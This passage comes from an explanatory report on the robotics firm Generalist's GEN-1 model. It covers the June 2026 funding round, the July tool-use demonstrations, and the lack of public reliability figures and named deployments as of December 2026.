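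The June 2026 funding round is evidence of investors' confidence. Radical Ventures led the $400 million investment, and two earlier investors, Nvidia's venture arm and Bezos Expeditions, also took part. The round brought Generalist's total funding to more than half a billion dollars. Investors investing this much may well have seen test records or spoken to customers, but they have not published what they learned. In *Teaching robots to use their hands* (2026), Scale Venture Partners explains its investment by forecasting that companies will adopt dexterous robots suddenly once the technology is reliable enough to trust, as happened with language models.

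Generalist's wording was a little more cautious in June than in April. In its funding announcement, it repeated that GEN-1 had crossed into commercial viability, but also wrote that the model had shown "traction toward the practical thresholds required for real deployments", which leaves open whether it had reached them. Generalist added that data from "real businesses" was helping to improve its models, which suggests that some partners were at least running trials.

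In July, Generalist showed GEN-1 using other hands and tools. A robot tightened four bolts with a power screwdriver, lowered eggs into a pot of water with tongs and mixed ingredients with a whisk. Staff also changed a robot's hand in the middle of a task, and the same model carried on with a different way of gripping. Generalist says a few of the new designs came from commercial uses. These demonstrations are evidence that GEN-1 can adapt to new equipment, which a factory with its own grippers would need.

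The July post adds almost nothing on reliability because it contains no success rates. The closest it comes is Castellanos's remark that the robot could use a tape dispenser up to ten times in a row. Even if nobody picked those ten uses from a longer recording, ten straight successes would show only that the success rate is at least about 74%, at 95% confidence. The extension to new tools therefore shows that GEN-1 can do more kinds of work than it did in April, but not that it succeeds at them 99% of the time.

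No named customer, count of working robots or independent measurement of GEN-1's reliability could be found as of early December 2026. Generalist's home page listed research posts but no account of a deployment. The public demonstration at Nvidia's conference in March used GEN-0, and Generalist ran the August tests of GEN-1.5 itself.

Manufacturers may be using GEN-1 without disclosing it, since they often keep their suppliers and production methods secret. A pilot can also take longer than the eight months since GEN-1 was announced. BMW's pilot with Figure lasted ten months, so a factory that began testing GEN-1 in April could still be deciding whether to buy it.
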